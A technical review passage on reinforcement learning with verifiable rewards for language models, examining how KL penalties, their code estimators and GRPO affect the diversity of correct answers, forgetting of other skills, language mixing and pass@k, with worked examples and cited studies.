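Zhu and colleagues explain that when training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. They conclude that penalising wrong tokens moves probability to plausible alternatives and preserves the model's prior knowledge.

In the running example, this preserves the order of A and B but not their ratio. Suppose training penalises one wrong answer with a step of size 1. A's logit rises by 0.2 and B's by 0.1, while the wrong answer's falls by 0.3. The wrong answer's probability drops from 70% to 59.4%. Of the 10.6 percentage points it loses, A gains about 8.0 and B about 2.7. A was twice as likely as B but gains three times as much, so the ratio of A to B rises from 2:1 to 2.2:1.

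Rewarding correct answers has exactly the same average effect. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising one total is the same objective as lowering the other. The possible rollouts in the example show this:

| Rollout | Chance | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in the wrong answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewarded | 20% | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
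| B, rewarded | 10% | −0.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Wrong answer, penalised | 70% | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Weighted by each answer's probability, the changes from A and B add up to +0.14, +0.07 and −0.21, and the changes from the wrong answer come to the same three numbers. With exact updates, the two halves would therefore move the policy along the same path.

When training uses only correct rollouts, drawing either A or B lowers the other's probability, so chance can separate them. When it uses only mistakes, both probabilities rise by amounts that depend only on their own values, so they stay equal if they start equal. Penalising mistakes therefore removes this random drift but keeps the average preference for the more likely answer. Its updates also stop when the model stops making mistakes, whereas rewarding correct rollouts with raw rewards keeps producing updates even on prompts the model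 always solves. These differences may explain much of what Zhu and colleagues measured, although clipping, the optimiser and shared parameters can also affect the two kinds of training differently.

### Rare words in wrong answers

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, are more worried about penalties. They tracked words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often start a new line of reasoning. Before training, the model often produced these words even when their probability was low. GRPO largely eliminated this, which Huang and colleagues blame on excessive penalties. Adding an entropy bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" more common, and performance collapsed even sooner.

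The disagreement may come from a factor in Zhu and colleagues' formula that PPO and GRPO cancel. In the formula, the penalty on a token in a wrong answer is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. For a 1% token this is only 0.0099. PPO and GRPO divide the token's current probability by its old one, which cancels the factor π and makes the penalty proportional to 1 − π, or 0.99 for the same token. A rare token that appears in a wrong answer therefore gets almost the largest possible push downwards.

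Huang and colleagues replace the lower clipping limit, which *DAPO* kept to protect rare tokens, with a more selective KL term. It protects a token in a wrong answer if the token's probability is among the lowest in the batch but still more than 2% of the most likely token's probability at that point. With this method, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, a gain of 2.66% over earlier methods. The GRPO runs that lost the exploratory words used both correct and incorrect rollouts, so penalties may not be the only reason the words disappeared.

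## Would keeping a small penalty preserve the proportions?

A small KL penalty may preserve the reference model's 2:1 ratio of A to B, because the best possible policy under a penalty keeps that ratio. Ordinary training without a penalty tends to move away from it. A study of path planning partly supports using a small penalty to preserve the proportions, but the argument relies on four assumptions, any of which can fail: correct answers earn exactly equal rewards, the model can represent the optimum, training reaches it, and the code computes the intended penalty.

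### Path planning with and without a penalty

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model, a one-layer transformer, to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Each prompt names a start and a target, and the model writes a path between them one node at a time. The model first learned from ten random paths for each of about 20% of the connected pairs of nodes. Wang and colleagues then trained it with policy gradients, giving a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. To measure diversity, they drew 100 paths for each pair and counted the distinct correct ones.

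Without a penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% and stayed there, while diversity kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs declined as diversity disappeared. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but was less accurate on the training pairs. Stronger penalties preserved more paths and lowered training accuracy further.

Finding only one distinct path in 100 samples indicates extreme concentration, because any other path with even a 5% share would almost always appear. The number of distinct paths is less informative about milder changes. In the running example, 100 samples would nearly always include both A and B whether their ratio was 2:1 or 14:1. This experiment therefore shows that the penalty preserved alternative paths, but not that it preserved their proportions.

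The paper also proves that, once the policy no longer makes mistakes, updates without a penalty never reduce the expected KL divergence from an even split among the correct next nodes to the policy's own split. Raw rewards still move the logits at random at this stage, and because the divergence is a convex function of the logits, the increases outweigh the decreases.

Suppose a policy gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third. Its divergence from an even split is 0.059. After one update of size 1 on a single rollout, the divergence is 0.215 if the rollout was A and 0.050 if it was B. The expected divergence is 0.160, nearly three times the starting value.

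This theorem supports a narrower conclusion than the experiment might suggest. It measures distance from an even split, so moving from the reference model's 2:1 split to 1:1 would count as an increase in diversity, even though it changes the proportions. The theorem also depends on raw rewards, because GRPO stops updating once every rollout is correct.

A second theorem describes where training can settle when there is a penalty. The earlier formula for strategies with different success rates now applies at each step of the path. A next node's probability is either zero or proportional to its reference probability times exp(success rate/β), where the success rate is the chance that a path through that node is valid. A softmax policy never gives a node exactly zero probability, and the penalty pushes the probability back up when it gets close to zero. Two next nodes with the same success rate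 therefore keep the ratio of their reference probabilities.

According to Wang and colleagues, if the reference model rarely chooses a good node, the penalty stops the node from disappearing but also limits how common it can become. They suggest that this explains why other studies disagree about the penalty, since it should help a model that is already capable and hold back a weak one.

### Small differences in reward

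GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised optimum itself often has little diversity. They compare the probabilities of two outputs at the optimum:

πᵦ(A) / πᵦ(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

The penalty preserves the reference model's ratio between two answers if their rewards are equal, but a small β exponentially magnifies any difference in reward. The paper concludes that there is effectively a single solution at β = 0.001.

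Many recipes add small terms to the reward, for length or format. Under the length rule in *DAPO*, for example, running about 20 tokens further past the soft limit costs 0.005. Suppose A and B are both correct but A loses 0.005 in this way:

| β | Factor in favour of B | Ratio of A to B at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.99:1 |
| 0.04 | 1.13 | 1.77:1 |
| 0.001 | 148 | 1:74 |
| 0.0001 | 5 × 10²¹ | B only |

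The optimum hardly changes at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, but at R1-Zero's 0.001 the order of A and B reverses. At that value, a reward difference of 0.0007 would cancel A's 2:1 lead. A smaller β therefore makes the proportions more sensitive to differences in reward, although it has no effect on them when the rewards are exactly equal.

GX-Chen and colleagues also count equal rewards as a cause of collapse. Their mathematics agrees with the earlier result about the conditioned reference, but their goal is different. They want the policy to cover all good solutions, and they object that the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. If the reference makes one correct answer 1,000 times as likely as another, so does the penalised optimum at every β. They consider this target collapsed, even though it succeeds in keeping the reference's proportions.

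Such lopsided preferences arise easily in long texts. If one solution's tokens are on average 1% more probable than another's, the first solution is about 1,000 times as likely over 700 tokens. This comparison is between single wordings, and a strategy that can be worded in many ways can still have a large total probability.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward rather than to the penalised target. It describes the KL penalty as only counteracting the collapse and needing careful tuning. When A and B earn equal rewards, expected reward favours neither, so the pressure must come from how training increases it, as with the extra factor of π(y) in ordinary gradient steps. But both papers imply that the strength of the penalty matters, not just its presence.

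### Models that cannot represent the optimum

Even with exactly equal rewards, a neural network may be unable to match the conditioned reference. Dymetman argues that a small β then favours concentration, because an accuracy gain of δ can offset an extra divergence of up to δ/β. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point offsets a divergence of 10, which is enough to justify putting all the probability on a correct output that the conditioned reference would give only once in 22,000 draws. In the running example, "always A" has an extra divergence of only 0.405, so an accuracy gain of 0.04 percentage points would justify abandoning B.

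Such gains are plausible because a model can always give one answer just by putting nearly all its probability on one token at each position. Reproducing the conditioned reference is harder, because the model has to adjust its probabilities at every branching point according to which continuations will eventually be correct. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that for some simple verifiers, no standard language model can reproduce the conditioned reference exactly.

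Dymetman's earlier example with three-token sequences, in which the model can't represent the conditioned reference, shows the effect of shrinking β. The calculations are exact, so sampling noise plays no part:

| β | Entropy of the trained policy | Probability of 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The reference model has an entropy of about 3.1 and the conditioned reference about 2.0. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and got the same pattern. At β = 0.02, average accuracy was 99.6% and average entropy was 0.23.

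Dymetman measured how far the final policy was from the conditioned reference using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the main experiment, the distance settled near 0.67 for small β. The same type of model can get as low as about 0.37, which Dymetman presents as evidence that the objective, not only the model's limits, causes the collapse.

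However, the policy at 0.37 may be much less accurate, since a total variation distance of 0.37 allows up to 37% of outputs to be wrong. Dymetman also found that the model minimising the KL divergence from the conditioned reference to the policy was right 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model's 35%. A fairer comparison is with other policies that are almost always correct. The conditioned reference gives about 51% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, so a fully accurate mixture of these three can come within about 0.49 of it. The model's limits and the demand for accuracy can therefore explain a distance of 0.49, but not the remaining 0.18.

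### The path to the optimum

Part of the concentration comes from how training searches for the optimum. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model that can represent the conditioned reference exactly, again using exact gradients and starting from the reference model. At small β, the policy still collapsed, because the steep gradient towards higher accuracy early in training pushed it close to a single output before it could approach the right mixture. Starting instead from a policy trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, though Dymetman gives no figures for this result.

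The running example shows how weak a small penalty can be along the way. With raw rewards and no penalty, ordinary gradient steps bring accuracy to 99% with A at 92.5% and B at 6.5%, a ratio of about 14:1. Consider what a penalty would do at this point. In a step of size 1, the reward increases log(A/B) by 0.0086. The penalty decreases it by 0.29 times β:

| β | Push from the reward | Pull from the penalty |
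|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0086 | 0.029 |
| 0.03 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 0.001 | 0.0086 | 0.0003 |

At β = 0.001, the penalty's pull towards 2:1 is only about a thirtieth as strong as the push away from it. GRPO widens this gap because it divides by the standard deviation, which at 99% accuracy makes the push ten times larger but does not affect a penalty in the loss. The two would then balance only at a β of about 0.3.

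As mistakes become rarer, the push fades, and with a correct penalty the ratio eventually returns to 2:1, but slowly. Even if the policy made no further mistakes, a penalty with β = 0.001 would need about 6,500 steps of size 1 to bring the ratio from 14:1 to 3:1, while reaching 99% accuracy takes only about 60 such steps. A run that stops soon after its accuracy levels off would therefore end with almost the same mix as a run without the penalty.

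This also suggests why a warm start helps. With a larger β, the pull overtakes the push while mistakes are still fairly common, so the ratio stays closer to 2:1. Lowering β gradually would then let accuracy rise from a policy that already has roughly the right mix, whereas starting at β = 0.001 skips this stage.

Natural-gradient steps avoid the detour, and adding a correct penalty with a fixed reference would not disturb their 2:1 ratio.

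### How code can compute the wrong penalty

Programs commonly estimate the divergence in one of two ways. K1 is log(π/π₀) for each sampled token. K3, which GRPO uses, is x − log x − 1, where x is π₀/π. Both give the right divergence on average. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it automatically. Of these four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

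Putting K1 in the loss removes the penalty altogether. Suppose training has moved the policy to 75% for A, 15% for B and 10% for the wrong answer, while the reference model still has 20%, 10% and 70%. The error then arises in three steps:

1. The program samples outputs and calculates log(π/π₀), which is 1.32 for A, 0.41 for B and −1.95 for the wrong answer. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these average 0.86, which is the correct divergence.
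2. The software differentiates this average. The reference probabilities are constants, so they disappear, and each sample contributes only the gradient of log π(y).
3. For A's logit, this gradient is 0.25 when the sample is A and −0.75 when it is anything else. A appears 75% of the time, so the average is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The averages for the other two logits are also zero.

The program would output a divergence of 0.86, but the penalty would not move the policy on average, because its gradient leaves out how changing the policy changes which outputs are sampled. To include that effect, the program has to multiply each sample's gradient by its value of log(π/π₀), which it does when K1 is in the reward.

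Here is the average change in each logit from all four versions of the penalty, per unit of β:

| Output | K1 in reward (correct) | K1 in loss | K3 in loss (GRPO) | K3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.35 | 0 | −0.55 | +0.20 |
| B | +0.07 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Wrong answer | +0.28 | 0 | +0.60 | −0.32 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. K3 is largest, at 4.05, for the wrong answer, because the policy produces that answer much less often than the reference model does. Subtracting 4.05 from the wrong answer's reward makes the policy produce it even less often.

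Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with five rollouts per prompt and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results broadly match the table:

- With K1 in the loss, training was unstable for the Llama model at three of the four values of β. Where Qwen's training remained stable, its accuracy was similar to that of a run with no penalty.
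- With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β.
- With K3 in the loss or K1 in the reward, training was stable, and lower values of β gave higher accuracy.

The correct version, with K1 in the reward, also led to higher accuracy than GRPO's version. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%.

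These accuracy gains don't show which version better preserves variety. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen's entropy was higher with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward. The divergence from the reference model to the policy, which is large when the policy drops outputs that the reference produces, was also smaller with K3 in the loss. By both measures, K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, kept the policy's outputs more varied even though its gradient is incorrect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) similarly reports that a penalty with swapped arguments gave weaker results on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and attributes them to entropy that was too high for mathematics.

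### What GRPO's version optimises

Since K3 in the loss acts like a KL penalty with its arguments swapped, it leads to a different optimum. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, the probability of each output at that optimum is

β · π₀(y) / ( c − r(y) ),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In small experiments with a limited number of possible outputs, the paper confirmed that training converges to this policy rather than the intended one.

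The two optima have the same ratio of A to B but different accuracies. With a 0/1 reward, every correct output has the same denominator, c − 1, so the ratio of A to B stays at 2:1. In the running example, at β = 0.1, the swapped penalty gives 93.2% accuracy and the intended one gives 99.99%. At β = 0.001, the swapped penalty gives 99.93%, and the intended one leaves practically no errors.

The swapped penalty also pulls harder towards 2:1 when A has 92.5% and B has 6.5%, lowering log(A/B) by 0.76 times β, more than twice as much as the correct penalty does. At β = 0.001, this pull is still less than a tenth of the push from the reward. It also comes in irregular bursts, because the program can directly raise a rare answer's probability only when it samples that answer.

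This analysis treats each answer as a single choice, but language models write answers token by token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* points out that token-by-token penalties ignore how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. This is true even if the program calculates the gradient at each token correctly.

The omission can change the balance between strategies. In the earlier example, the reference model uses an algebraic method two thirds of the time, with 60% success, and otherwise a geometric method, with 90% success. To avoid all mistakes, a policy must change the later tokens of the algebraic method more than those of the geometric one. The divergence on those tokens is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, for the algebraic method and 0.11 for the geometric method. A penalty on whole outputs counts this later divergence against each method, and in the small-β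 limit it gives the conditioned reference's split of 57% to 43%. A token-by-token penalty leaves it out of the choice of method, so the split stays at 67% to 33%. The error here favours the more common method, but it is small compared with a drift from 2:1 to 14:1.

### Comparing trained models

Shah and colleagues also compared runs with and without a penalty, but only by pass@1. On a code-reasoning task, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on rollouts from the current policy with β at either 0 or 0.1, and the run without a penalty was the most accurate. On Countdown, a number puzzle, they used rollouts from older versions of the policy, as large training systems often do to save time. Training was unstable without a penalty, but β = 0.005 kept it stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. A small penalty can therefore stabilise training even if it does little to preserve the proportions.

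Wang and colleagues also tested what a model learns and forgets. After the initial supervised training, they ran reinforcement learning on a set of node pairs that included some new pairs and left out some familiar ones. Runs with β = 0 or β = 0.0001 learned the new pairs much better than runs with stronger penalties. With β = 0, however, the model continued to forget the familiar pairs that were left out. The very small penalty, β = 0.0001, gave the best overall balance. The experiment measured accuracy by always taking the most likely next node, so it doesn't show how many different paths the model kept.

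Other evidence suggests that a standard penalty doesn't reliably protect variety in larger models. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that pass@k often falls during training on verifiable rewards even as pass@1 rises. According to Dymetman, the paper identifies the usual KL penalty as a main cause of lost diversity and finds that other divergences improve both scores. But pass@k can also fall because a model has stopped solving some problems altogether, so it only indirectly measures how the model divides its probability among correct answers.

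A fair test also has to compare policies with the same accuracy. In the path-planning study, the penalised models kept more paths but were less accurate on their training pairs. Stopping an unpenalised run early would also have left it less accurate and more varied. In the running example, ordinary training without a penalty reaches 90% accuracy with A and B in a 5:1 ratio, while a fully converged run with a correct penalty and β = 0.33 has the same accuracy and a 2:1 ratio. The two policies would have identical pass@k on this prompt, so detecting the difference would require counting how often each gives A and B.

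## How far do models move from the reference without a penalty?

Models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty usually stay closer to their reference model than models trained on example outputs, and they lose fewer of their other skills. They may still change the relative proportions of correct answers. A policy must diverge somewhat from the reference to become more accurate, so the useful measure is how far it moves beyond the minimum needed for its accuracy.

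### Splitting the divergence into three parts

Write p for the policy's accuracy and q for the reference model's. The policy gives a correct output y the probability p · s(y), where s(y) is the output's share of the correct probability. The reference model gives it q · s₀(y). For every correct output, then,

log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) = log(p/q) + log( s(y)/s₀(y) ).

A fraction p of the policy's samples are correct, so these outputs contribute p · log(p/q) to the average, plus p times the divergence between the two within-correct distributions. The same steps for wrong outputs, with 1 − p and 1 − q, complete the sum:

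KL(π ‖ π₀) = accuracy cost + p · KL(within correct) + (1 − p) · KL(within wrong),

accuracy cost = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

The accuracy term of the divergence depends only on the two accuracies, and Dymetman shows that no policy can reach accuracy p with a divergence smaller than this term. For a fully correct policy, the term equals −log q, which is 1.20 nats in the running example (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The rest of that policy's divergence comes from its departure from the conditioned reference.

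In the running example, training to 99% accuracy with natural-gradient steps moves the model 1.14 nats from the reference, all of it due to the increase in accuracy. Ordinary gradient steps move it 1.35 nats. The increase in accuracy again accounts for 1.14 of these, or about 85%, and the change in the ratio of A to B from 2:1 to 14:1 adds only 0.21.

### Lost strategies and changed wording

A model can lose a correct strategy even when its excess KL divergence is small. If a strategy has 10% of the reference's probability on correct answers, dropping it and keeping the others in proportion adds only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats.

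Harmless changes of wording can add much more to the excess than abandoning a strategy does. Suppose half of the reference model's solutions begin with "We" and half with "Let", whatever the strategy. A policy that keeps A and B at 2:1 but always begins with "We" has an excess of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Abandoning B adds 0.41. Ten independent habits of this kind would add 6.9, and a preference for longer or shorter solutions also counts as movement. The within-correct part can be split into the change in the strategies' shares and the average change of wording within each strategy, but someone first has to sort the outputs into strategies.

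The minimum movement needed for full accuracy differs between prompts, so calculating it from a benchmark's average accuracy gives too low a figure. Suppose a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another 59% of the time. Its average accuracy is 30%, which would imply a minimum of 1.20 nats. The two problems actually need 4.61 and 0.53 nats, an average of 2.57. Using the lower figure can make necessary movement look like excess.

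### Changes at individual tokens

Divergence adds up over tokens, so a very small divergence per token can total more than the minimum required for a model's gain in accuracy. If every AIME 2024 problem had improved as much as R1-Zero's average, from 15.6% to 77.9%, that minimum would be 0.96 nats per response, or about 0.0001 nats per token in a 10,000-token response.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO, which uses no KL penalty. At each position in the trained model's responses to AIME 2024 problems, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This divergence is a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds log 2. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions.

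Small changes at the remaining 17% of positions can still add up to a large divergence. In a 10,000-token response, that is 1,700 positions. If the KL divergence at those positions averaged just 0.01 nats, the total would be 17 nats, which is more than the minimum for a problem that the reference model solves once in ten million attempts. This calculation only shows the scale, because Jensen–Shannon figures can't be converted into KL.

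The conditioned reference would also produce sparse changes. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive its probability for each next token, which is the reference model's probability times the chance of success after that token, divided by the chance of success before it. Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and goes on to succeed 20% of the time after the first and 45% after the second. The conditioned reference gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%. A token that doesn't change the chance of success keeps its original probability. Sparse changes therefore don't show whether a policy has kept the reference model's proportions among correct answers.

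In the team's token-swapping experiments, inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's responses progressively recovered the accuracy gain. Inserting similarly few of the original model's tokens into the trained model's responses returned accuracy to the original level. Divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the team thinks the model makes its main branching decisions. Some of the movement therefore probably affects the choice of approach, although the experiments did not count strategies.

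A model from the SimpleRL project, whose recipe kept a penalty, had near-zero divergence at more than 98% of positions. The penalty may not be the reason, because SimpleRL and DAPO also clip updates differently. In DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tightening the upper clipping limit alone made the changes sparser.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO without a penalty with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of models on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding. With GRPO, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, models that reached similar accuracy scored substantially worse on those benchmarks, especially when the new task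 was mathematics. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model learning to pick up a can.

The supervised mathematics examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry examples from GPT-4o, so the model was learning to imitate a different model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task. At the same accuracy, GRPO and a version that learned only from the model's own correct rollouts stayed much closer to the reference than the two methods that used fixed outputs from elsewhere. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning moved 1.5-billion-parameter models furthest, but GRPO moved them substantially further than ordinary instruction tuning did.

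Shenfeld and colleagues built ParityMNIST, a task small enough to train to convergence. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 6. The researchers first trained the network on this task, using randomly chosen correct labels, while also training it to recognise clothes. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

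One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. If the starting network spread its correct probability evenly over five labels, this target is log 5, or 1.61 nats, beyond the minimum. Another version alternated between two labels for each parity, and its target is 0.92 nats beyond the minimum under the same assumption. The extra distance comes from the choice of labels, and supervised training need not go so far. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) raises the same concern about another comparison, in which one objective fitted only new data and the other fitted a mixture that included old behaviour.

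An "oracle" version of supervised training used the fully correct labels closest to the starting network. The paper measures closeness by the divergence from the network to the labels, which is infinite if the network gives any probability to a wrong digit. All fully correct labels share this infinite part, and without it the closest distribution is the conditioned reference. Training on that distribution caused less forgetting than GRPO. If divergence determines forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, GRPO had not reached the minimum divergence, although their theorem predicts that it should. Ordinary gradient steps would explain this, since they favour whichever correct answer is already most likely.

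### Distances for whole outputs

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the number puzzle Countdown. For two small models they report the forward KL, from the initial model to the trained one. Some values are in the hundreds, so they must be totals for whole outputs. Each cell gives this divergence, then the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points:

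| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, another model's correct outputs | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, its own initial correct outputs | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, another model's correct outputs | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, its own initial correct outputs | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
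| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

These GRPO runs show how far a model can move from the reference even with a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.05). They don't directly measure movement without a penalty.

Forward KL has a similar split, which *Denser ≠ Better* also derives. The weights on the within-correct and within-wrong parts are q and 1 − q, and the accuracy cost becomes

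q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The divergence needed to raise accuracy can't exceed log(1/(1 − p)). That is 4.6 nats for a model that is wrong 1% of the time and 13.8 for one that is wrong once in a million attempts. The Countdown figures of 34.9 and 70.6 are far higher, so most of that movement must be among correct outputs or among wrong ones. If the initial model was usually wrong, wrong outputs get most of the weight in the divergence. The smaller figures for IFEval and MMLU don't show how much of the movement was necessary.

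The results of supervised training on the model's own outputs are harder to reconcile with the oracle experiment. The training data consisted of five samples per prompt from the initial model, with the wrong ones removed, so the target was the conditioned reference. Yet both models moved hundreds of nats on Countdown and forgot far more than with GRPO. They probably learned the particular samples, since they made two passes over at most five solutions per prompt, out of thousands of possible wordings. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain in accuracy. Generating new samples at the start of each pass worked better, with little or no forgetting. A language model can therefore move far from the reference even when its training target is the closest distribution that gives only correct answers.

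### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in ParityMNIST (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. In their language models, forward KL explained 71%.

Later evidence for a link between KL and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks (R² of about 0.27). Llama moved 70.6 nats when trained with GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen moved 3.0 nats on MMLU and lost 14 points on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six results for each model and task. *Mechanistic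 origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. It found that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal circuits than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly.

Even if forward KL were reliably linked to forgetting, we could learn little from it about the balance between A and B. In the running example, ordinary gradient steps reach 99% accuracy with a forward KL of 2.71. Only 0.09 of that comes from the change in the ratio of A to B from 2:1 to 14:1, and nearly all the rest comes from the model no longer giving the wrong answer. A model can therefore keep its unrelated skills while most of its correct solutions to the training problems converge on one strategy.

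### Does a penalty reduce forgetting?

*Retaining by Doing* compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. So the low forgetting in most of these runs did not depend on the penalty.

*Denser ≠ Better* trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, without a penalty. GRPO ended above the starting model in every category tested. A self-distillation method, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen extra information such as a solution, learned faster but fell from 56% to 34% on mathematics by the end. It also changed the weights more, but its learning rate was ten times GRPO's, so the comparison is weak evidence about which objective changes the model less. GRPO's run was also short, at most 50 steps per subject.

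The effect of removing the penalty may change with longer training. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text did better on visual mathematics without the penalty for most of the run, but its performance then began to decline while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did consistently better on general benchmarks.

### Reasoning in mixed languages

R1-Zero was trained with a weak penalty, but its reasoning was still hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared groups of models on 500 mathematics problems in both languages. Models trained with verifiable rewards mixed languages most, followed by base models, then models trained on examples or human preferences. *Language Mixing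 in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that harder tasks produce more mixing, and that it occurs mainly in the reasoning, while final answers tend to stay in the user's language.

These comparisons involve models that differ in much more than the penalty, but a small β would probably do little. If the reference model mixes languages in 1% of its correct outputs, a policy that always mixes them has an excess of log 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this excess is 0.0046, so a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy would outweigh it.

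Language mixing could increase even with a perfectly optimised KL penalty. Suppose the reference model mixes languages in 10% of its outputs, and is right in 60% of those outputs but only 30% of the others. The reference conditioned on correctness then mixes languages in about 18% of its outputs.

Rewarding consistent language addresses the problem directly. DeepSeek's language reward, the proportion of words in the target language, slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded, and recovered with a language reward without losing accuracy. The paper's own GRPO run, with β = 0 and automatic checks on language and format, reduced language leaks from 3.5% to zero.

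## What do measurements on trained models show?

In tasks where researchers can count the correct solutions, training usually leaves a model using fewer of them. Much of the debate relies on pass@k, which measures how many problems a model can solve and is only indirect evidence of how it divides its probability among correct answers. Even the most direct studies do not compare each solution's share of that probability with its share in the reference model.

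### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

The debate largely goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models came from the SimpleRL project, which kept a KL penalty and started from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128.

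Yue and colleagues found the same crossover for DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, both trained without a penalty, even though these models began with a lead of nearly 30%. The crossover therefore occurs both with and without a penalty.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses explain little of its success there. For the trained model, 23 of 25 did.

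*The Invisible Leash* (2025) made six comparisons between trained models and their base models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the problems that their base models could solve. They also solved some new ones, but even the 14-billion-parameter models lost more than they gained.

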